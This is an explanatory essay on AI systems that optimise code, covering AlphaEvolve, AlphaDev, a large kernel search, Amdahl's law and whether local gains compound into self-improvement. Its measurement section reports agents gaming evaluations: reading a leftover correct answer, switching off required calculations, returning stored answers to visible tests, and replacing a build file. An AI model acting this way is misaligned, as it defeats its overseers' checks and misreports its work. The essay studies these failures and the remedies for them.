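# Small code optimisations found by AI systems, and how far their gains compound

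## Local optimisations, architectures and the claim about them

Software optimisation means changing a program so that it does the same job with less time, memory or electricity. Programmers do this by hand, and compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, have long done some of it automatically. AI systems now do it too. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in the next section, a language model proposes changes to code and an automatic test picks out the ones that help. Some of the code these systems speed up is used to train and run AI models, so a faster program may in turn help to build a better optimiser. People disagree about how far this can go, and much of the disagreement is about what kinds of change these systems can make.

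As an example, a small program keeps a million bank accounts in dollars and calculates their total in euros every night. It stores each account as one record (account number, name, postcode, balance), with the records one after another in memory. For each record, a loop looks up the exchange rate, converts the balance and adds the result to a total.

A local optimisation is a change to a small part of a program that makes it faster or cheaper to run without changing its results or overall structure. For example, suppose a program loops through a million accounts every night to compute a total, and looks up the exchange rate each time. The rate is the same for every account, so a programmer can move the lookup out of the loop and do it once a night. This changes two lines, the total stays the same, and nobody working on the rest of the program needs to know about it.

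The programmer could also change how the program stores its data. Processors fetch memory in blocks, commonly of 64 bytes. If a record fills 64 bytes and the balance only 8 of them, the loop fetches eight times as much data as it uses. If the program instead keeps all the balances in one list, all the names in another and so on, the balances sit side by side and each fetch brings in eight of them. Johnny's Software Lab's *Memory Access Pattern and Performance* describes this as a move from strided access, where a program skips through memory at regular intervals, to sequential access. Performance gets worse as those intervals get longer.

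But this is a small redesign, because the code that opens, closes and sorts accounts or prints statements also expects a record, and all of it has to change. That code must also keep the lists in the same order, which the old program never had to do, so that entry 512 in the list of names and entry 512 in the list of balances belong to the same person. If a programmer sorts one list and forgets the others, customers receive each other's statements.

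There is no sharp border between the two. The programmer could leave the records alone and keep an extra copy of the balances for the nightly sum, which is less work but leaves two sets of balances to keep in step. Language models often seem to make this sort of compromise. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark that tests them on speeding up real code repositories, the models added caches (stored copies of earlier results) and fast paths (shortcuts for common cases) where experts restructured the code so that each element took less computation to handle.

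### Two meanings of "architecture"

A program's architecture is how it is divided into parts and how those parts store data and communicate. A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of layers and operations that turn input into output. People arguing about what AI can redesign often switch between the two meanings.

Local optimisations and new architectures are easy to confuse because a neural network is also a piece of code. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) treats the discovery of new network designs as a search through programs. Each candidate is a module that takes in a block of numbers and returns another block of the same dimensions and type, so the code around it can stay the same. Its score is its average performance over several tasks and model sizes. A drastic change to the network may thus be a short edit to the program, but it is not a local optimisation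 in the sense above, since a different network gives different outputs. Conversely, engineers who spread a training program over ten thousand chips may have to reorganise all of the software without changing the network.

"Architecture search" refers only to neural networks. Fortune (2026) describes it as an automated way to optimise the design of an AI model. It reports that critics of autoresearch, an agent by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs its own experiments on training code, said he had rediscovered part of this older work. Karpathy replied that the older methods were not nearly as powerful. They tend to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try.

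### Three claims in one

The view that AI can polish code but not rethink it, and that its gains will therefore stay modest, joins three claims:

1. AI systems find local optimisations from which most software benefits.
2. AI systems cannot redesign a whole architecture.
3. Local gains therefore do not add up to large self-improvement.

Different people have argued for different parts of this claim. Dan Luu addresses the benefit to most software in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, arguing that optimisations only the largest or most lucrative projects could once afford are now worth doing elsewhere. His argument is about the cost of tuning each program individually. Most software could also benefit if an AI system speeds up one library that a great many programs call. Evidence for one of these routes is not necessarily evidence for the other, and a benefit that reaches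 most software may still be very small.

MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), an article about a paper on AI and software engineering, gives an earlier version of the limit on redesign. In the future it describes, AI does the drudgery, such as untangling old code and moving it to new systems, while human engineers keep architecture and design. The researchers warned that even this still faced serious obstacles. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) provides more recent support. It tests models on improvements that a compiler cannot make by itself. The models did comparatively well at removing redundant computation. They failed most persistently when they had to substitute another algorithm, or change the data representation and control flow together. Such changes require a model to rewrite more of the program, update several dependent parts consistently, and preserve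 rules that the original code leaves unstated, much like the rule about entry 512. These failures are evidence that models are unreliable at redesign, but the claim is that they cannot do it. A single well-documented redesign would disprove that, even if models seldom manage one.

The closest published argument for a limit on self-improvement is *Lossy self-improvement*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects. He describes the early improvements from language models as local optimisations. He expects AI to make the industry very good at improving its current approaches, but not to produce the paradigm shifts that new categories of AI would need. He thinks friction will cancel out much of the gain from models improving themselves, so that progress looks closer to a straight line than to an explosion.

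### Speedup and baseline

The standard measure of improvement is speedup, the old running time divided by the new, so a 2x speedup halves the running time. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) uses this measure. The old running time is that of a particular version of the code, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the speedup.

Teaching material from FastCode shows how much a reported speedup depends on its baseline. A Python program that multiplies two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows, takes 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours. The same program takes 2,387 seconds in Java and 1,156 in C. Swapping the order of two loops in the C version, a very local edit, cuts the time to 178 seconds. That is a speedup of 6.5x over the original C version and 118x over the Python version, and both figures are correct. Even after the swap, the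 program reached less than a tenth of one percent of the machine's peak speed. Large speedups are easy to get when the baseline is this slow, so a report of "118x" is nearly useless without its baseline.

### Amdahl's law

The FastCode program does only one thing. Most programs do many, and an optimisation usually speeds up one of them. Say that this part takes a share f of the old running time, and that a change makes the part s times as fast. The rest of the program, a share of 1 − f, takes as long as before. The new running time, as Microsoft's *Amdahl’s Law* (2005) sets it out, is then just a weighted average:

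new time = (1 − f) × old time + f × (old time / s)

Speedup is old time over new time. Dividing the old time by this expression makes it cancel, which leaves Amdahl's law:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 20 of them sorting, so f is 20%. If an AI system finds a way to sort twice as fast (s = 2), sorting takes 10 seconds and everything else still takes 80. The program then runs in 90 seconds, a total speedup of 100/90, or about 1.11x. Sorting ten times as fast would give 1.22x. If sorting took no time at all, the program would still take 80 seconds, a speedup of 1.25x. This is the upper limit, 1/(1 − f), which the total speedup approaches as s grows.

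The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, though Amdahl (1967) contains no equation. He was arguing against machines made of many processors. About 40% of executed instructions went to data housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, and this alone would limit the speedup from extra processors to between five and seven times. If 20% of the work cannot be sped up, the formula limits the overall speedup to 1/0.2, or 5x, which matches his lower figure.

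Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one part of a program, but local changes to many parts can still add up to a large gain. Once the sorting is twice as fast, it takes only 10 of the program's 90 seconds. Doubling its speed again would save only five seconds, so it makes more sense to work on the parts that take the other 80. If separate local changes doubled the speed of every part, the whole program would run twice as fast without any redesign.

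### Cumulative gain and compounding

The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, have worked in roughly this way for years. They make what they call microoptimizations, which typically each save 0.1% of processor cycles, or 0.05%, or less. Ordinary timing cannot detect savings that small, so the developers count cycles with a tool called cachegrind. Hipp, SQLite's author, reported that one new version did 50% more work with the same number of cycles than a release from 16 months before, and he credited hundreds of these changes rather than better query plans. This is a speedup of 1.5x, so the same work takes a third less time. If every change had brought exactly 0.05%, it would have taken about 810 of them. According to the notes for another SQLite release, that release was three times as fast as the much older version 3.3.9.

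This is cumulative gain, the product of separate speedups, each measured against the version that the previous change produced. Gains compound only when they make later gains larger or quicker to find, and a faster SQLite does not help Hipp think of his next change. If a programmer needs ten hours to find an improvement, eight for thinking and two for waiting while a test runs, and she makes the test twice as fast, her next improvement takes nine hours, which is a small amount of compounding. Amdahl's law applies to her search as it did to the sorting. While the thinking still takes eight hours, a faster test cannot speed up the search by more than 1.25x. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the system that makes the next improvements, matters so much in this debate because it could speed up the thinking as well. Economists have built formal models of that feedback,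 and a later section discusses those summarised by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI.

People in the industry often move from claiming cumulative gain to claiming compounding without distinguishing the two. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, the AI company Anthropic describes its "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it do more with the same chips. With a 4x multiplier, a model that needed 100 units of computing power needs 25. The company says that these multipliers stack, which is cumulative gain. It then says that it expects its model Claude to discover them entirely by itself, so that their number will "grow faster and faster", which is compounding. The stacking is simple arithmetic, but the increasing rate of discovery is a forecast, which the company made to people it wanted to buy its shares.

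### From local gains to modest gains

The argument about self-improvement needs at least one further premise to conclude that the gains will be modest. Suppose an AI system can make only local changes, and every week it finds one that makes the training of AI models 1% faster. Training would run 1.68 times as fast after a year and about 13 times as fast after five years, even if faster training never helped the system find further changes sooner. The premises about local changes and redesign would all be true of this system, but its gains would not be modest.

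One possibility is that local gains run out. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and Thompson expected substantial gains from better software, algorithms and hardware, but thought they would be uneven and meet diminishing returns. That seems right for any one piece of code, which can only get so fast. It is less clear for software as a whole, where gains may have been uneven partly because few programs justified an expert's time. Luu thinks the cost of that expert work has fallen.

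Another premise of the sceptical view is that the gains that matter most come from a few big ideas, not many small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this some support. It suggests that much of the measured gain in AI training efficiency may come from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with computing power. But Epoch AI also calls the existing estimates extremely uncertain, and thinks that most of the progress might come from better data. A change with a large effect may also need only a small edit to the code. The premise would therefore support the sceptical view only if AI systems were unable to find changes of this kind.

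The parts that AI speeds up may also be too small a share of the work of building AI. The frictions Lambert describes in Interconnects are mostly of this kind. He argues that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers juggle many at once. He invokes Amdahl's law to argue that each added agent helps less, since agents resemble one another and wait for the same few people. He also argues that humans will keep deciding who gets the computing power. These limits apply whether or not AI can redesign anything. Lambert expects AI models to move on from writing kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, to choosing neural network architectures, and he still does not expect progress to take off.

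## How AI search finds faster code

AlphaEvolve needs two things from its user: a program that already works and an automatic way to score it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next as an evolutionary algorithm, a search that makes altered copies of good candidates and uses a score to decide which of them to build on. Applied to speed, the loop comes down to a few lines:

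```
archive = [starting program, with its speed]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose programs from archive
    prompt = task + parent + examples + their scores
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = parent with edit applied
    if child passes the correctness tests:
        time it and add it to archive
return the fastest program in archive
```

Before the loop starts, the user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. In the bank program from the previous section, she might mark the nightly sum but not the code that opens accounts and prints statements. This choice limits what the search can find. If the layout of the records is outside the marked blocks, the search can't change it, however good the model is.

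She also writes the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. For the bank program, the evaluator could compare the total in euros with the known correct total and return the speedup.

The prompt contains the parent program, some earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user adds, such as equations or a research paper. The model usually returns a list of replacements, each quoting an exact stretch of the current code and giving its new text. For short programs, or when small changes aren't enough, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite the whole program instead. The 2025 version used two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

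Most suggestions are not useful, so the evaluator can run quick tests first and save longer ones for the candidates that pass. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. It has to spread evaluations that long over many machines, because later edits build on earlier results and a slow test delays them.

The loop must also choose which program to edit next. If it always picked the fastest, the archive would soon fill with near copies of that program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes one countermeasure, the island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions another, MAP-Elites, which groups programs by traits such as length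 and complexity and keeps good ones of each kind. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) introduced DeepEvolve, a related system that by default keeps up to 25 programs on five islands. It picks the best program on an island as the next parent with probability 0.7 and explores with probability 0.3.

The way these systems generate candidates has changed since 2025. AlphaEvolve and similar systems normally ask a model for each candidate in a single request, and the model cannot run code before it answers. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps the archive and the islands but uses a persistent agent to edit the code, and this agent runs its own experiments between the formal evaluations.

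### Search before language models

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a "code superoptimization agent". Superoptimisation is much older than language models. Massalin introduced the term in 1987 for a program that tried every possible sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found one that did the same job as a given program. This works only for very short programs. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 312 million sequences of five. A computer that tests a million sequences a second could test them all in about five minutes, but it would need about 3,100 years to test all sequences of ten.

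Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their program, STOKE, makes random changes to a sequence of instructions and scores each result. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016), which tried to learn which changes are worth proposing, gives the score as a cost that the search tries to lower:

cost = (weight 1 × mismatch with the original's output) + (weight 2 × running time)

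STOKE accepts any change that improves a program's score for correctness and speed. It also accepts some changes that worsen the score, with a probability that shrinks as the score gets worse. This lets it go through a slower or even incorrect program to reach a better one. STOKE could handle only code without loops. Starting from unoptimised machine code, it matched or beat the compiler gcc at its full optimisation setting, and sometimes beat experts' handwritten assembly code.

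AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, whereas STOKE made changes at random. A random change to a 300-line program will nearly always break it. A model trained on a great deal of code can propose a change that compiles, affects several functions and has some reason behind it. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, worked on single functions of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of model outputs and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve works on files of up to hundreds of lines using thousands of outputs, and Novikov and colleagues found that it does better as the model improves.

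Larger programs are harder to verify. For a few instructions, STOKE could run a symbolic validator, a tool that checks whether the new code matches the original on every possible input. Such proofs are rarely practical for long programs, so evaluators for those programs depend mostly on tests, which can miss errors.

### A search over 235 kernels

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger search, in which more than a thousand agents ran at once. The system, built at Amazon, writes kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip. The team tested it on SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 real AI models. For each problem, the agents got a definition of the operation in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, but no fast kernel to start from.

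The agents' only memory is a separate archive for each problem, a database that holds every correct kernel with its timings and parent kernel. A controller, which is itself a language model, searches the archive, picks a kernel to build on or asks for a fresh design, and gives each "child" agent one direction to try. The child writes and compiles the code, times it on a B200, and normally stops at its first correct kernel. The controller and children all run on Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed the same throughout. Because the archive is stored outside the model, engineers could stop all the agents, repair the scaffold and restart them without losing progress.

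All 235 final kernels passed the benchmark site's correctness tests. On the 209 problems that the team entered on the public leaderboards, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's reference baseline as of 11 November 2026, according to the site's own timing. This average is a geometric mean, the usual average for ratios. Results ranged from one kernel that ran 1,062 times as fast as the baseline to two that were slower than it.

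The kernels ran 11.2x faster than the code produced by torch.compile, PyTorch's own optimiser. This is partly because torch.compile is a slower baseline than the benchmark's, and partly because Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed than the site's. Qu and colleagues treat the comparison with the benchmark's baseline as the one that matters. The kernels also seem to have room for improvement. On two of the leaderboards, the benchmark's estimate for a perfect kernel on the hardware is about 10x the baseline speed, and Amazon's kernels reached 4.04x and 3.62x. But the first 2% of candidates brought 81% of the total gain in score.

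To find out what the controller contributed, the team compared it on 38 problems with a coded tree search, which chooses the next parent by formula:

priority = speed / best speed + 0.7 × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of kernels in the archive and n is the number of times the search has already built on the kernel being scored. The first term raises the priority of fast kernels, and the second raises the priority of those the search has rarely built on. In an archive of 100, a kernel with half the best speed that has never been built on gets a priority of 2.0. The best kernel, if it has already been built on ten times, gets 1.45, so the search builds on the slower one first.

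Given 24 hours each, the language-model controller ended with a faster kernel than the coded search on 35 of the 38 problems, by about 14% on average. It had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the team compared the two after equal numbers of candidates, the controller was ahead on only 15 problems and behind on 23, so its choices were no better than the formula's. It won because it kept all its agents busy, while the coded search left agent slots empty as it waited for whole batches to finish. A coded search that filled those slots might have done as well. The team ran each version only once per problem, and on an earlier scaffold.

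Another episode suggests that the number of tests matters more than clever choices. Early on, each agent reserved a chip for its whole job, including the compiling, which doesn't use the chip. Every chip was reserved and had about five jobs in its queue, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time. The engineers moved compiling out of the reservation and made some other repairs. The system then evaluated 3.6x as many candidates per hour on the same chips, with the same number of agent slots.

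Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits this kind of search. More agents would only have made that queue longer. But the team never varied the number of agents to test this, and the 3.6x came from several changes together, so their conclusion is only a reasonable interpretation of one system. The programmer in the previous section spent eight hours thinking and two waiting for a test, but when a thousand agents do the thinking, waiting takes up most of the time.

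### Why the search favours local changes

An evaluator can test a small edit to a loop in seconds, and if the edit helps, the speedup appears at once. A redesign may need several edits before it brings any benefit. Suppose that the bank program takes 100 seconds a night, and that an AI system could either move the exchange-rate lookup out of the loop or replace the records with lists:

| Version of the program | Seconds |
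|---|---|
| Original | 100 |
| Lookup moved out of the loop | 95 |
| Balances in lists; the other code still needs records, so the program converts them back | 130 |
| Sorting uses lists too | 110 |
| Everything uses lists | 60 |

A loop that builds only on the fastest program so far will keep the 95-second version and drop the 130-second one, so it never reaches 60 seconds, even if the model proposes the right first step. If the model leaves out the conversion back to records, the program fails its tests and the loop discards it without timing it.

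An archive helps because it keeps the slower program available. Suppose an island holds five programs, and the loop picks one of the five at random 30% of the time and the best one otherwise. The 130-second version then becomes the parent in about 6% of the steps. But the next edit also has to continue the conversion, and the 110-second version then has to be picked at random in the same way.

Larger edits avoid the problem more directly. If the model makes all three changes at once, the evaluator times only the finished 60-second program. A model that gets each change right four times out of five will get all three right about half the time, if the errors are independent. With twenty changes that depend on each other, it will get them all right about 1% of the time. Agents that can run code and correct mistakes before the formal evaluation should do better, but larger redesigns are still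 harder.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of four AI search systems on mathematical problems and programming contests, and used a language model to label every edit. The most common edits tuned numbers already in the program. These were less useful than changes to the program's structure, which were among the edits most likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

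These programs were small enough that a single edit could change their structure, which makes them an easy test of redesign. The runs were also short, at 100 steps each, and the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one. This leaves little room for a redesign that needs a dozen edits.

*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, argues that AlphaEvolve cannot choose to restructure a program at one step and refine it at another, so it makes architectural changes only when random variation happens to produce them. ResearchEVO makes that choice explicitly, and switches to restructuring when refinement stops producing improvements. However, users can put any instructions they like in AlphaEvolve's prompts, so this seems to be more a fault of its defaults than a limit of the method.

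CompoundingKernel shows that a search can reach faster code through versions that are slower at first. One of its problems was a language-model layer that uses low-precision numbers. When the kernel on the eventual best path had reached 9.71x the baseline speed, the controller assigned an attempt to replace the attention part with a version that used the B200's newer instructions. The new kernel reached only 1.52x, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded it. The next attempt identified a shortage of registers, the processor's fastest storage, and brought the kernel to 7.10x. A third attempt combined the new attention part with the best kernel from another line and reached 13.97x, a new record for the run. The path eventually led to 27.36x, by Amazon's own timing.

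But the best kernel that did not descend from the slow one reached 24.87x, so the detour improved the final speed by about 10%. The true benefit may be smaller, because the slow kernel's descendants made up 93% of the archive and the other lines had far fewer tries. Only 41 of the 235 problems had such a detour, in which a step on the path to the best kernel lost at least 10% of its parent's speed.

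The agents also rarely changed design without being prompted. The team told those in four stuck runs to try a structural change, but they almost never did, so the team could not tell whether such changes would help. With a later mode for stuck runs, 77.8% of the children that received a direction switched to a different family of designs, compared with 3.6% in matched runs without the mode. The evidence on how the mode affected scores was inconclusive.

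So the preference for small changes is strong, but the scaffold can weaken it. All of this redesign, however, took place inside single kernels. The kernels were long, with a median of about 7,000 lines, but each had fixed inputs and outputs, and an evaluator could test it alone. Even a complete rewrite of a kernel is therefore a local optimisation within the AI model that uses it.

### How measurement fails

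A search keeps any program that scores well, even if it did so by luck. If timings vary randomly by about 1% and a system tries 1,000 edits that make no difference, the luckiest will look about 3% faster. CompoundingKernel therefore times each candidate 50 times after ten warm-up runs, and empties one of the chip's caches before every run.

Repetition doesn't help when the program exploits the test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, had achieved speedups of up to 100x. Within a day, users found that the most striking result depended on a fault in the evaluation script. According to Qu and colleagues, the script calculated the correct answer for comparison and left it in memory that was then reused, so the kernel could pick it up without doing the work. Sakana acknowledged the fault and withdrew the claims.

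There are many other cases like this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix on how often agents' optimisations improve only the measured score. The researchers took 43 tasks from KernelBench, an older benchmark of GPU kernels, and during the search showed the agent only how fast its kernel ran by itself. They then used the kernel in training a complete AI model and measured the training speed. On ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the researchers then used the full set. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the first measurement but not the second.

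By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were reward hacking. The study used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran each search for 100 steps. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that really improved grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues think the early steps find most of the real gains, and the search then increasingly selects exploits.

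The word "hacking" is a little strong for some of these failures. Some agents did cheat, for example by switching off calculations that training needs. But if a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and an agent honestly makes it twice as fast, Amdahl's law gives a total speedup of only 1.01x, which measurement noise can easily hide. The study would count that kernel as a hack if measured training speed didn't rise. On ALE-Bench, the failures are a form of overfitting, in which a program does better on the visible test cases than on the others. The 73.8% is therefore a measure of how often a faster kernel failed to make training faster, and a much weaker guide to how often agents cheated. The first rate matters more for whether faster kernels will speed up AI development.

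Pelleriti and colleagues saw similar overfitting when they rescored contest programs on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, two systems had both improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

The main part of *SpecBench*, which is about writing software to a specification, contains a clearer case of a search selecting a cheat over a real solution. An agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C. One candidate was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it could use only the visible score.

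In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that agents also took shortcuts when optimising ordinary programs. They asked seven combinations of model and coding agent to speed up 12 deliberately slow C programs. Some of the first speedups were implausibly large, including one of 492.8x, so they examined how the agents had achieved them. In several cases, the agent had worked out the expected answers from the test procedure and made the program output them directly. One agent replaced a file that the build was supposed to create.

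The audit lists seven such cases. The researchers discarded one and reran the other six under stricter rules, which gave speedups between 0.99x and 13.1x. Both extremes came from a solver for large systems of equations, on which Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 had used the same shortcut. With the shortcut forbidden, Kimi found no speedup, while GPT-5.5 reached 13.1x. An agent that cheats may therefore also be able to find a real speedup. These figures are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are, because a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases and each agent had only one run per task.

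Cui and colleagues also point out that the line between tuning and a shortcut is unclear. A bank that always has about a million accounts may well want a program tuned to that number, and engineers do this kind of tuning on purpose. It becomes a shortcut when changing the account numbers removes the speedup.

### What the remedies achieve

One cheap remedy is to ask the model to check itself. Zhao and colleagues tried this under the name of retrospection: at some steps the model looked back over the search for signs of reward hacking, and any warning went into its later prompts. The results depended heavily on when it did so:

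| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking on KernelBench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews at 15% of steps helped and reviews at 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so some of the improvement may be chance. The setting that did best on KernelBench did worst on ALE-Bench. Even with self-review at its best, more than half of the kernel optimisations produced no real gain.

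Better tests also don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on one database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that could already do the work but had no signal to do it, and can make results worse when the task is too hard for the agent.

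*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second agent to inspect each candidate and reject exploits before they enter the archive. The CompoundingKernel team relied mainly on checks that run outside the model. Its agents never saw the official scores. A separate program tested 94.9% of the kernels that became the best so far, using input sizes and extreme values that were not in the benchmark, and 95.9% of those tested passed. Limiting this test to new bests saved chip time, since only 2.6% of all candidates needed it.

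These checks sometimes made the results look worse. One kernel ran at 1.62x the baseline but produced numbers too large for its format on extreme inputs, so the team dropped it and accepted 0.48x for the time being. On another problem, the fastest kernel had a rounding error that grew with input size, and fixing it cut the speedup from 5.73x to 4.17x. The search continued from the fixed version and eventually reached 15.20x.

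The team also had to repair its checks. For a while, its scorer accepted evaluations that had skipped some inputs, and some of the best results fell once the engineers noticed. They had also looked for tools that could prove a kernel correct, but the best candidate covered only about 16% of the problems.

These results don't establish whether a faster kernel makes a whole AI system faster. Qu and colleagues plan to test this next by putting their kernels into software that serves AI models to users. They expect a smaller gain than from the kernels alone, because that software already uses well-tuned libraries.

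## Optimising code that most software shares

Programmers usually sort data by calling a routine from a standard library, the ready-made code that comes with a programming language. They can get a faster routine by rebuilding their programs with the new version of the library. This makes standard libraries the best place to test the claim that most software benefits from the local optimisations AI systems find.

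### AlphaDev and the sorting library

The best-known example is AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that did not use a language model. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) framed writing a sorting routine as a single-player game and trained AlphaDev to play it.

The game begins with an empty program. Each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic processor command such as copying a number from memory into a register or comparing two registers. Before each move, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on some test lists. It earns one reward for correctness, based on how well the output matches the sorted lists, and another for speed. For programs without branches (points where the processor chooses between two paths), the speed reward penalises every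 extra instruction, because length predicts running time well. For programs with branches, the team used measured running times.

AlphaDev learned in much the same way as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go. A neural network suggests moves and predicts the final reward, a search explores the promising continuations, and the network then trains on the games it has played.

AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program. The human program was a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each put two numbers in order. Its last steps worked out the smallest of three numbers A, B and C, but an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so comparing A with B was enough. The team then spent more than three days ruling out every shorter program, about 10^32 of them, so 17 is the minimum. AlphaDev also cut the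 program for five numbers from 46 instructions to 42, and matched the human program for four.

The team translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to the standard library of LLVM, an open-source compiler project. The maintainers accepted them, which was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Sorting five numbers became up to 70% faster, and sorting more than 250,000 numbers became about 1.7% faster.

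Removing one instruction out of 18 can't explain a gain of 70%. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the shortcut and the absence of branches, but programmers were already using sorting networks to write branch-free code long before AlphaDev. Much of the 70% therefore probably came from bringing a known technique into a library that wasn't using it. The learning method also wasn't essential for the three shortest sorts. When the team started a random search like STOKE's from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on all of them with less computing.

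AlphaDev did better than the random search on routines that accept lists of varying length. The human routine for up to four numbers checks the length and then runs a separate sorting network for two, three or four. AlphaDev redesigned this routine, though it has only a few dozen instructions. For lists of three or four numbers, the new version sorts the first three and then puts any fourth in its place with a simplified step. It takes about 5% less time than the human routine.

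### Why the gain shrinks on long lists

Sorting a long list means splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces, and AlphaDev's routines handle only the smallest. In a simplified version, a program divides 250,000 numbers into a lower and an upper half, then keeps dividing each piece the same way until the pieces hold about four numbers. This takes about 16 rounds, each of which goes through the whole list, before the short sorts begin.

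Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the time spent sorting a long list goes to short sorts. If making the short sorts 1.7 times as fast cut the total time by 1.7%, they had been taking about 4% of it, so even reducing their time to zero would save only about 4%. The saving is smaller for a whole program that does other work too. If it spends a tenth of its time sorting long lists, AlphaDev's change cuts its running time by 0.17%.

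DeepMind estimated that programs call these routines trillions of times a day, but the number of calls is a poor guide to the amount of computing saved. If each call took one nanosecond less, roughly the time of a few instructions, a trillion calls a day would use about 17 minutes less processor time.

AlphaDev then improved other shared code. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports a hashing routine that is 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that helps a program find the matching record. The routine is now in Abseil, an open-source library. AlphaDev also produced a routine that decodes numbers in Google's standard data format about three times as fast when it decodes one number at a time. Mankowitz and Michi said that working in assembly had limits as programs grew, and that they were trying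 C++ instead. Two years later, AlphaEvolve edited ordinary source code.

### A ceiling for shared routines

The best evidence for the total savings possible from improving shared routines comes from a study of Google's data centres. *Profiling a Warehouse-Scale Computer* (IEEE Computer Society, 2016) reports profiling more than 20,000 machines over three years. According to the Computing Community Consortium's summary (2015), the study found no large hotspots within single workloads, but a few common low-level functions took nearly a third of processor cycles across all of them.

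If these functions take 30% of the time, Amdahl's law gives the following:

| Cut in the time that common routines take | Cut in total processor time | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1.03x |
| 50% | 15% | 1.18x |
| 100% | 30% | 1.43x |

The total savings are a little smaller if "10% better" means 1.1 times as fast, which saves 2.7%, and "50% better" means 1.5 times as fast, which saves 10%.

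The last row is impossible, since copying and decoding data will always take some time. The first row seems more realistic than the second, because engineers have already worked on these routines for years. A company with a million processor cores could free 30,000 of them by changing a small amount of code to cut the time these routines take by 10%. The figures describe one company about a decade ago, and the share on a phone or in a small firm's data centre could be quite different.

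### Better decisions inside the compiler

A compiler can improve the other 70%, because it translates the whole program. One of its most important decisions is which function calls to inline, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. If the bank program calls a small function to convert each balance into euros, inlining saves a million calls a night. Many copies make a program larger, but if only one place calls the function, the compiler can delete the original and the program may shrink. Finding the best combination of calls to inline is impractical for large programs, so compilers use heuristics, rules of thumb that engineers write and adjust by hand.

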